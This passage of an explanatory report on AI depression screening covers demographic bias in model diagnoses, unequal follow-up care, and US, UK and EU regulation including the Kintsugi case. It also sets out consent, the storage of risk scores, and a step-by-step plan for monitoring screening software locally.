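One odd result casts doubt on the size of these effects. In 720 attempts, the models never diagnosed depression in a White woman, but they diagnosed it in about half of the White men. Even the smaller Llama model, which diagnosed depression in 62% of all ambiguous cases, never did so for a White woman. Clinicians, by contrast, are known to diagnose depression more readily in women. An accidental difference in wording between the groups' case descriptions could produce the same result. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, and they have published the descriptions, so other researchers can check.

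The test also didn't let the models ask questions or express doubt. Because an ambiguous case has no correct answer, the results show inconsistency between groups but not which group got the wrong diagnosis. The models were old or inexpensive, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and were chosen because the public and low-budget clinics use models like them. Newer models may do better. But the language models that assessed recorded interviews, described earlier, were also less accurate at assessing depression in non-White participants, so the problem is probably not confined to this experiment.

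### Who gets care after a flag

Patients whose conditions are detected equally may still be treated unequally. *Demographic Disparities in Diagnosis and Treatment of Anxiety and Depressive Disorders* (2025) studied Americans who had survived head and neck cancer and had a diagnosis of anxiety or depression. Within two years of their cancer diagnosis, 50% of the White patients and 41% of the Black patients had received medication for their anxiety or depression. Only about 4% of the Black patients had any psychotherapy, so it did not make up the difference. The figures can't show how much of the gap is due to what doctors offered and how much to what patients wanted.

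The share of patients who start treatment doesn't always differ by race or ethnicity. *Predictive modeling of initiation and delayed mental health contact for depression* covered 127,423 American patients with a first diagnosis of depression, and found that 85% of White patients and 86% of both Black and Hispanic patients started treatment. Because the study included only diagnosed patients, it can't show whether ill people in each group were equally likely to be diagnosed. Starting treatment also doesn't mean that a patient received enough of it, because some patients stop after one prescription.

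The gap between countries is much wider. According to *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026), 23% of people with depression in high-income countries receive at least minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. A phone-based test could find many more cases in a poor country at little cost, but most of the people it found would have nowhere to get treatment. The score may also be less reliable there. *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry* (Doukas, Galanis and colleagues, 2026) notes that developed countries supply too much of the data behind psychiatric models.

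### Whether poorer patients will get only the machine

Machine assessment is so cheap that it could become the only assessment some patients get. Limbic Access costs an English service between £4.20 and £6.59 per referral, far less than an hour of a clinician's time. A health system short of money might use software to assess everyone and reserve its clinicians for patients who can pay or who know how to insist on seeing one.

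A chatbot may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise see nobody. The same argument supports assessment by lay workers where there are no psychiatrists. It doesn't apply where a chatbot replaces an existing clinic. Patients who can't explain themselves well in writing would then lose the person who might have noticed what was wrong.

There is little direct evidence on whether this is happening. In the English services that use chatbots, a clinician still assesses everyone who enters treatment. NICE expects clinicians to spend any time saved on better conversations with the same patients. But in Rollwage and colleagues' study, assessments took 41.6 minutes on average for chatbot users and 54.4 minutes for other patients, partly because the service booked shorter appointments for people whose answers suggested a simple problem. Patients may lose nothing if the clinician would have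 spent the extra time reading out questionnaires, but a shorter assessment also leaves less time to discover anything the chatbot missed.

In Sattler's study, patients who answered the PHQ-9 online had much lower odds of a referral to psychiatry than those who answered at the clinic (odds ratio 0.23), although they were more likely to have moderate or severe depression. They were also more likely to complete a fuller questionnaire about suicide (odds ratio 2.41), which may have shown that many of them didn't need a psychiatrist. The study doesn't show which group got better care. The online group contained fewer Hispanic, Latino and older patients, so in this case the people with less access to the technology were more likely to be referred to a psychiatrist.

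Inequality could also take the opposite form, with poorer patients shut out of the technology. Doukas and colleagues expect this to happen with expensive methods, such as brain scans and genetic tests, and with monitoring that requires a smartphone. They also warn that people with severe depression or schizophrenia may opt out of such tools, so that the benefits go mainly to people with milder illness. Only eight of the 62 works they reviewed were original empirical studies, so these concerns are mostly reasoned predictions.

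What happens after a cheap test largely determines whether it divides patients into two tiers. To check, a health service could compare rich and poor neighbourhoods on the share of flagged patients who speak to a clinician, how long they wait and how long the conversation lasts.

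## Approval, consent and monitoring in use

The purpose a maker claims for a screening tool mostly determines whether a regulator checks it before patients use it. An app for noticing stress can usually go on sale without review, but if the maker claims that the same app detects depression, the maker needs evidence and, in most cases, permission.

### When a screening tool is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The software doesn't have to give the final diagnosis. *FDA Perspective* (Gupta, 2025), a presentation by an FDA official, includes among these devices any digital product meant to contribute to the assessment or monitoring of a patient's mental health. A tool that warns a GP that a patient may be depressed is therefore normally a device.

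American law exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions. Broadly, the professional must be able to check the basis for each recommendation, and the software must not analyse medical images or signals. A program that shows which past diagnoses and prescriptions raised a patient's risk is more likely to qualify than one that calculates a score from the patient's voice. Software that patients use by themselves does not qualify.

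Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If a new kind of device has no equivalent and its risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route instead. A successful De Novo request creates a category that later products can enter through 510(k).

The FDA can attach conditions to a new category. Gupta lists clinical testing before sale and plans for managing risks and for checking performance after sale. The company also has to choose a suitable reference standard, explain how the tool fits with existing ways of assessing patients, and specify how closely a clinician will be involved. The FDA has authorised products such as Canvas Dx, which helps clinicians diagnose autism in children from videos and answers about behaviour.

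According to *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (Moen, 2026), no chatbot has permission to diagnose a mental disorder. The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, and *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among them. The law firm Steptoe reports that the first authorised device in which patients talk to a language model is a diabetes app. A fixed algorithm calculates the insulin doses, and the language model only handles the conversation.

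In November 2025 the FDA asked its advisory committee on digital health about a hypothetical product that would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members thought this much riskier than a therapy program that a doctor prescribes. They believed AI could not yet reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity or detect suicidal thoughts, all of which diagnosis requires. They wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials and a way for the software to stop or call for help when it is uncertain. Models have improved since then, but a company would still have to run the trials.

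The committee's advice does not bind the FDA, which has not yet turned it into rules. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

The agency is also testing a looser approach in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets a company ask the FDA not to enforce its authorisation requirement while the company collects data from real patients. Depression is one of the conditions covered. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains that a clinician must supervise the care and that patients must give enhanced consent. MedTech Dive reports that Limbic, the company behind the English referral chatbot, has joined the pilot with an AI voice agent that delivers therapy by telephone. This is treatment rather than screening, but the pilot could show whether evidence gathered after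 launch is good enough to replace some of the evidence now required before it.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also regulates products according to the maker's intended purpose. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can certify their own products, but an outside organisation called an approved body must check riskier devices. NICE then advises the NHS on whether a product is worth using. Its three-year permission for Limbic Access and Wysa's referral assistant was advice of this kind and did not replace device regulation.

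Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs approval from a notified body, the EU's equivalent of an approved body. The AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" AI, including data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. Medical device makers asked for an exemption from these duties but did not get one, as their trade association MedTech Europe (2026) confirmed.

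The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

For a depression screening tool in a GP practice, the relevant date would normally be August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a device counts as high-risk AI when a notified body must assess it, so a few self-certified devices may not be classed as high-risk. Software that only adds up a PHQ-9 score by a fixed rule is probably not AI under the Act, though it may still be a medical device. The earlier date would apply if someone used similar software to choose job applicants or set the price of life insurance.

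### Wellness products and general chatbots

The FDA does not review low-risk products that only promote general wellness. Its guidance, revised in January 2026, allows claims about managing stress but not about treating an anxiety disorder. Companies can sometimes change a product so that it qualifies as a wellness product. Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* that the FDA sent the wearables company Whoop a warning letter about the feature, then dropped the matter after Whoop altered it to meet the wellness requirements.

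General chatbots are outside the rules for a similar reason. Their makers offer them for all kinds of tasks and state that they are not for diagnosis or treatment. The advisory committee's chair excluded them from the November meeting at the outset. Yet anyone can ask a general chatbot to go through the PHQ-9 and explain the score, as a regulated screening tool would.

Speakers at the meeting disagreed about whether this matters. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at a company that sells a wellness chatbot, told the committee that existing rules already deal with the main risks of such products. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, replied in effect that people don't stay in one category, because a user with mild worries can be in crisis a week later. Zuckerman's point is stronger for depression, because an app's label doesn't affect how ill its users are.

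### How Kintsugi closed

Kintsugi, the Californian voice software company mentioned earlier, planned to sell a tool that would screen for depression and anxiety using about 20 seconds of speech. It wanted FDA authorisation through the De Novo route but closed in February 2026 without getting it.

Accounts of Kintsugi's closure differ. In *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, Hart writes that the company failed to get clearance in time and ran out of money "waiting for its final submission". In *4 Years in Limbo*, the newsletter writer Nico describes nearly four years of waiting for clearance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through the FDA process, states in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that Kintsugi never filed its application.

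First-hand documents support Innolitics's account. Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, spoke at the advisory committee meeting on 6 November 2025. The FDA's minutes refer to an "upcoming" De Novo submission, which shows that Kintsugi had not yet applied, although one of Chang's slides mentions a study "in its FDA De Novo submission". Her slides, in *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, also list four one-hour pre-submission meetings with the FDA between 2022 and 2025. Companies use these meetings to get advice before they apply.

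Kintsugi closed about three months later. In the closure letter, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang blames timing, luck and a "distressed market", and mentions no refusal. The FDA almost certainly did not reject an application from Kintsugi, because the company never made one and the long delay was in preparing it.

### Whether regulation blocked a useful tool

Kintsugi spent more than $16 million on the FDA process and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish, according to Nico. Chang told Hart that much of the time went into teaching the regulator about AI, and government shutdowns caused further delays. Innolitics argues that regulators should also count the harm of not having a tool, since patients go undetected while a company prepares its application. It adds that companies calling their products "wellness" tools avoid the expense and face few consequences, so the rules punish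 those that try to comply.

That last complaint is fair. The claim that patients lost a useful tool is harder to support, because Kintsugi had not finished collecting its evidence. According to Chang's slides, the 2025 meeting with the FDA was about how to design studies of the tool's precision, its clinical usefulness and how people would use it, so Kintsugi could not yet have had results from those studies.

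The slides also describe a version with a sensitivity and specificity of at least 75% that gives no definite result for 35% of patients. Chang argued that even this would be a huge improvement, because American doctors screen for depression at fewer than 4% of primary care visits. Suppose that 1,000 patients use it, 100 of them are depressed, and the indefinite results are spread evenly. The tool would correctly flag about 49 of the depressed patients, miss 16 and give no definite result for 35. It would also flag about 146 people who were not depressed, or three for every depressed patient it flagged.

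More screening does not necessarily improve health, either. Kintsugi's software was meant to give the clinician a discreet cue during the visit. In the German trial GET.FEEDBACK.GP, described earlier, giving GPs their patients' PHQ-9 results just before the visit made almost no difference to depression six months later. To justify Innolitics' argument, a voice score would have to improve patients' depression more than those results did.

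Authorisation might not have saved the company. Innolitics points out that Pear Therapeutics had three authorised digital treatments and still went bankrupt in 2023, with $12.7 million in revenue against $136 million in expenses. Insurers want proof that a product works in ordinary care, and companies that have spent their money on authorisation can't afford to provide it. Innolitics would accept a smaller study before sale in exchange for continuous monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable for low-risk tools, provided that the regulator withdraws those that fail.

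### What open release allows

Kintsugi put its model on the website Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The model's documentation page, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, states that the model is not for diagnosis without clinical oversight and works only on recordings of one person speaking English. The licence does not require users to follow this advice. Somebody has published *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*, a smaller version that can run on a user's own device. Once copies like this exist, nobody can recall the model or find out who is using it.

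An unsupervised user could easily misread the output. The software's top category, "severe depression", corresponds to a PHQ-9 score of 15 or more, but on the usual PHQ-9 scale, 15 to 19 is "moderately severe" and only 20 or more is "severe". Somebody who tests the model at home could therefore get a more alarming label than the questionnaire would give. The published accuracy figures also come from an earlier version of the model.

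Hart suggests that employers or insurers might use the software without the safeguards that health care normally requires. Chang replies that the organisations with the strongest motives to do so also face the highest barriers, and that underuse is the more realistic risk. That may be true of a large insurer with a legal department, but it is less convincing for a small firm that records its job interviews.

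Open release lets independent researchers choose new thresholds and check accuracy by group, because Kintsugi's *dam-dataset* includes the model's scores, participants' questionnaire results and demographic details for about 15,000 cases. But a company that builds a screening product on the model will still need authorisation. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed records of training and testing that regulators expect.

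### Consent to a second use

Patients who agree to let software write notes from a recorded visit have not necessarily agreed to a test for depression. Chang's slides describe Kintsugi's software as running in the background of a call, "invisible to the patient". The company presented this as an advantage because nobody had to fill in a form, but patients can't refuse a test they don't know about.

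One argument against asking each patient for consent is that consent forms reduce coverage, perhaps most among people ashamed of their symptoms. Another is that health services already use records to estimate the risk of heart disease, usually with only a general notice, though those models mostly use facts that patients know are in their records. Voice analysis produces information that patients have not disclosed and may not have admitted to themselves. Patients who later find out about the analysis may say less to their doctor, which would make depression harder to detect.

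The kind of permission needed should depend on how the data will be used. For voice or transcript analysis, the practice should ask before it records, separately from any question about note-taking, and a refusal should not affect the patient's care. The recording may also include a partner or an interpreter, who should be told too. For a model that reads existing records, a clear notice and an easy way to opt out may be enough if the result only prompts a conversation. Developers who want to train new models on the data need a separate legal basis and, in most cases, an ethics committee's approval.

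### What a stored score can do

A risk score can stay on file after the reason for it has passed. In the earlier PHQ-9 example, all 13,500 people with false alarms may still have a high score on their records years later.

The consequences of a risk flag depend on the country and on who can see the record. American health insurers generally can't charge more for an existing illness, but life and disability insurers can usually ask for an applicant's records and might treat a "40% risk of depression" as a history of depression. Most employers have no right to see medical records, but pilots and police officers often have to pass medical examinations and may have to explain an old flag. In a custody dispute, one parent's lawyer might ask the court for the other parent's records and present the risk estimate as evidence of instability.

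Deleting every score would prevent these problems, but it would also remove the evidence clinicians need to show why they acted and the past predictions needed to check a model's accuracy. A practice could keep the raw scores in a separate database for monitoring, with tight limits on access. The patient's main record would then contain only the clinician's conclusion, such as "positive screen, no depression found at interview, poor sleep due to new baby", which is much harder to misuse than a bare number.

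### Monitoring a system in use

Authorisation relies on a product's performance in past studies. At the advisory committee meeting, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth argued that developers should keep testing their own systems while the FDA audits the process. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen wanted companies to deal with changes in performance before the FDA lets them sell a product. Under either approach, a practice needs its own checks, because neither the FDA nor the developer will know how many flagged patients the practice has failed to call.

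#### Step 1: run the software silently

For the first few months, the software should score patients without showing anyone the results. This reveals how many patients it would flag, how often data are missing and whether scores arrive in time, but not how clinicians will react to a flag. Patients continue to get their usual care, including direct questions about suicide where the practice normally asks them. Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran its suicide model this way for 11 months before testing the alerts described earlier.

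#### Step 2: check accuracy on local patients

The practice, or more realistically a group of practices, then needs reference interviews with both the patients the software flagged and those it did not flag. Suppose the software has scored 10,000 patients and flagged 2,200. Interviewers see 200 flagged patients, chosen at random, and find depression in 78 (39%). They also see 200 unflagged patients and find it in four (2%).

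Scaling up gives 858 depressed people among those flagged and 156 among those cleared, so the estimated sensitivity is 858 / (858 + 156), or 85%. The estimate depends heavily on the four missed cases the interviewers found. If they had found eight, it would have been 73%. Interviewing more people who scored just below the threshold, where most missed cases are likely to be, makes the estimate more reliable if the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

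Haroz and colleagues' study shows why checking models locally is worthwhile. One existing suicide risk model did much better than another on the same patients, and staff at the site could not have known in advance which one would.

#### Step 3: match the flags to the staff

If a practice screens 400 patients a month and the PHQ-9 flags 22% of them, talking to those 88 people for half an hour each will take 44 hours. A practice with only 20 hours to spare can manage 40 conversations.

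The practice could raise the cutoff and see the 40 people with the highest scores. This would probably find the most severe illness, but the practice would also hold positive results for 48 other people and call none of them. It could instead keep the usual cutoff and screen only about 180 patients a month, so that everyone with a positive result gets a conversation. In either case, anyone who reports suicidal thoughts needs a prompt response, whatever their total score. REACH VET, the American veterans' programme, keeps its workload predictable by flagging a fixed 0.1% of patients at each facility.

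#### Step 4: report results by group

The practice should compare groups of patients at every stage, from being invited to receiving care. Useful comparisons include those by language and age as well as by sex and ethnicity. Practices that use the same software will usually have to pool their data to have enough cases.

#### Step 5: check for drift

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time. It can happen when different patients join the practice, doctors start recording things differently, or the company updates the software.

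The simplest check is to count flags. If the tool usually flags 88 in 400 each month, the count will vary by chance between about 71 and 105 in roughly 95% of months. A count of 130 suggests that something has changed, but doesn't show what. If the tool is a language model, the practice or its supplier should also keep a fixed set of transcripts with agreed answers and rerun the model on them after every update. Researchers from MIT asked the FDA to require companies to provide access for independent tests of this kind.

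If a model flags patients at high risk of suicide and follow-up care prevents some attempts, fewer attempts will occur than the model predicted, which can look like drift. Recalibrating the model to this lower rate would lower the scores of the patients whom the follow-up is protecting. The practice therefore needs to record who received care after a flag and account for that care before changing the model.

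#### Step 6: decide in advance when to switch it off

People who have spent months installing a system will be reluctant to stop using it, so the practice should write its rule for stopping before use begins. The limits in this table are invented examples.

| Check | How often | Pause the software if |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time for a conversation | Weekly | More than 10% of flagged patients have waited over two weeks |
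| Number of flags | Monthly | It is outside the expected range for two months and nobody can explain why |
| Fixed set of test cases | After each update | More than 2% of the results change |
| Interviews with flagged and cleared patients | Yearly | Estimated sensitivity is below 75% |
| Serious incidents | Immediately | A software fault may have delayed help for a patient in crisis |

During a pause, the practice can return to paper questionnaires or ordinary consultations, but it still has to follow up the patients already flagged. If the fault produced false all-clears, staff also need to find and contact the people who received them. The rule should name someone who can switch the software off at once, without waiting for the supplier to agree that there is a problem.
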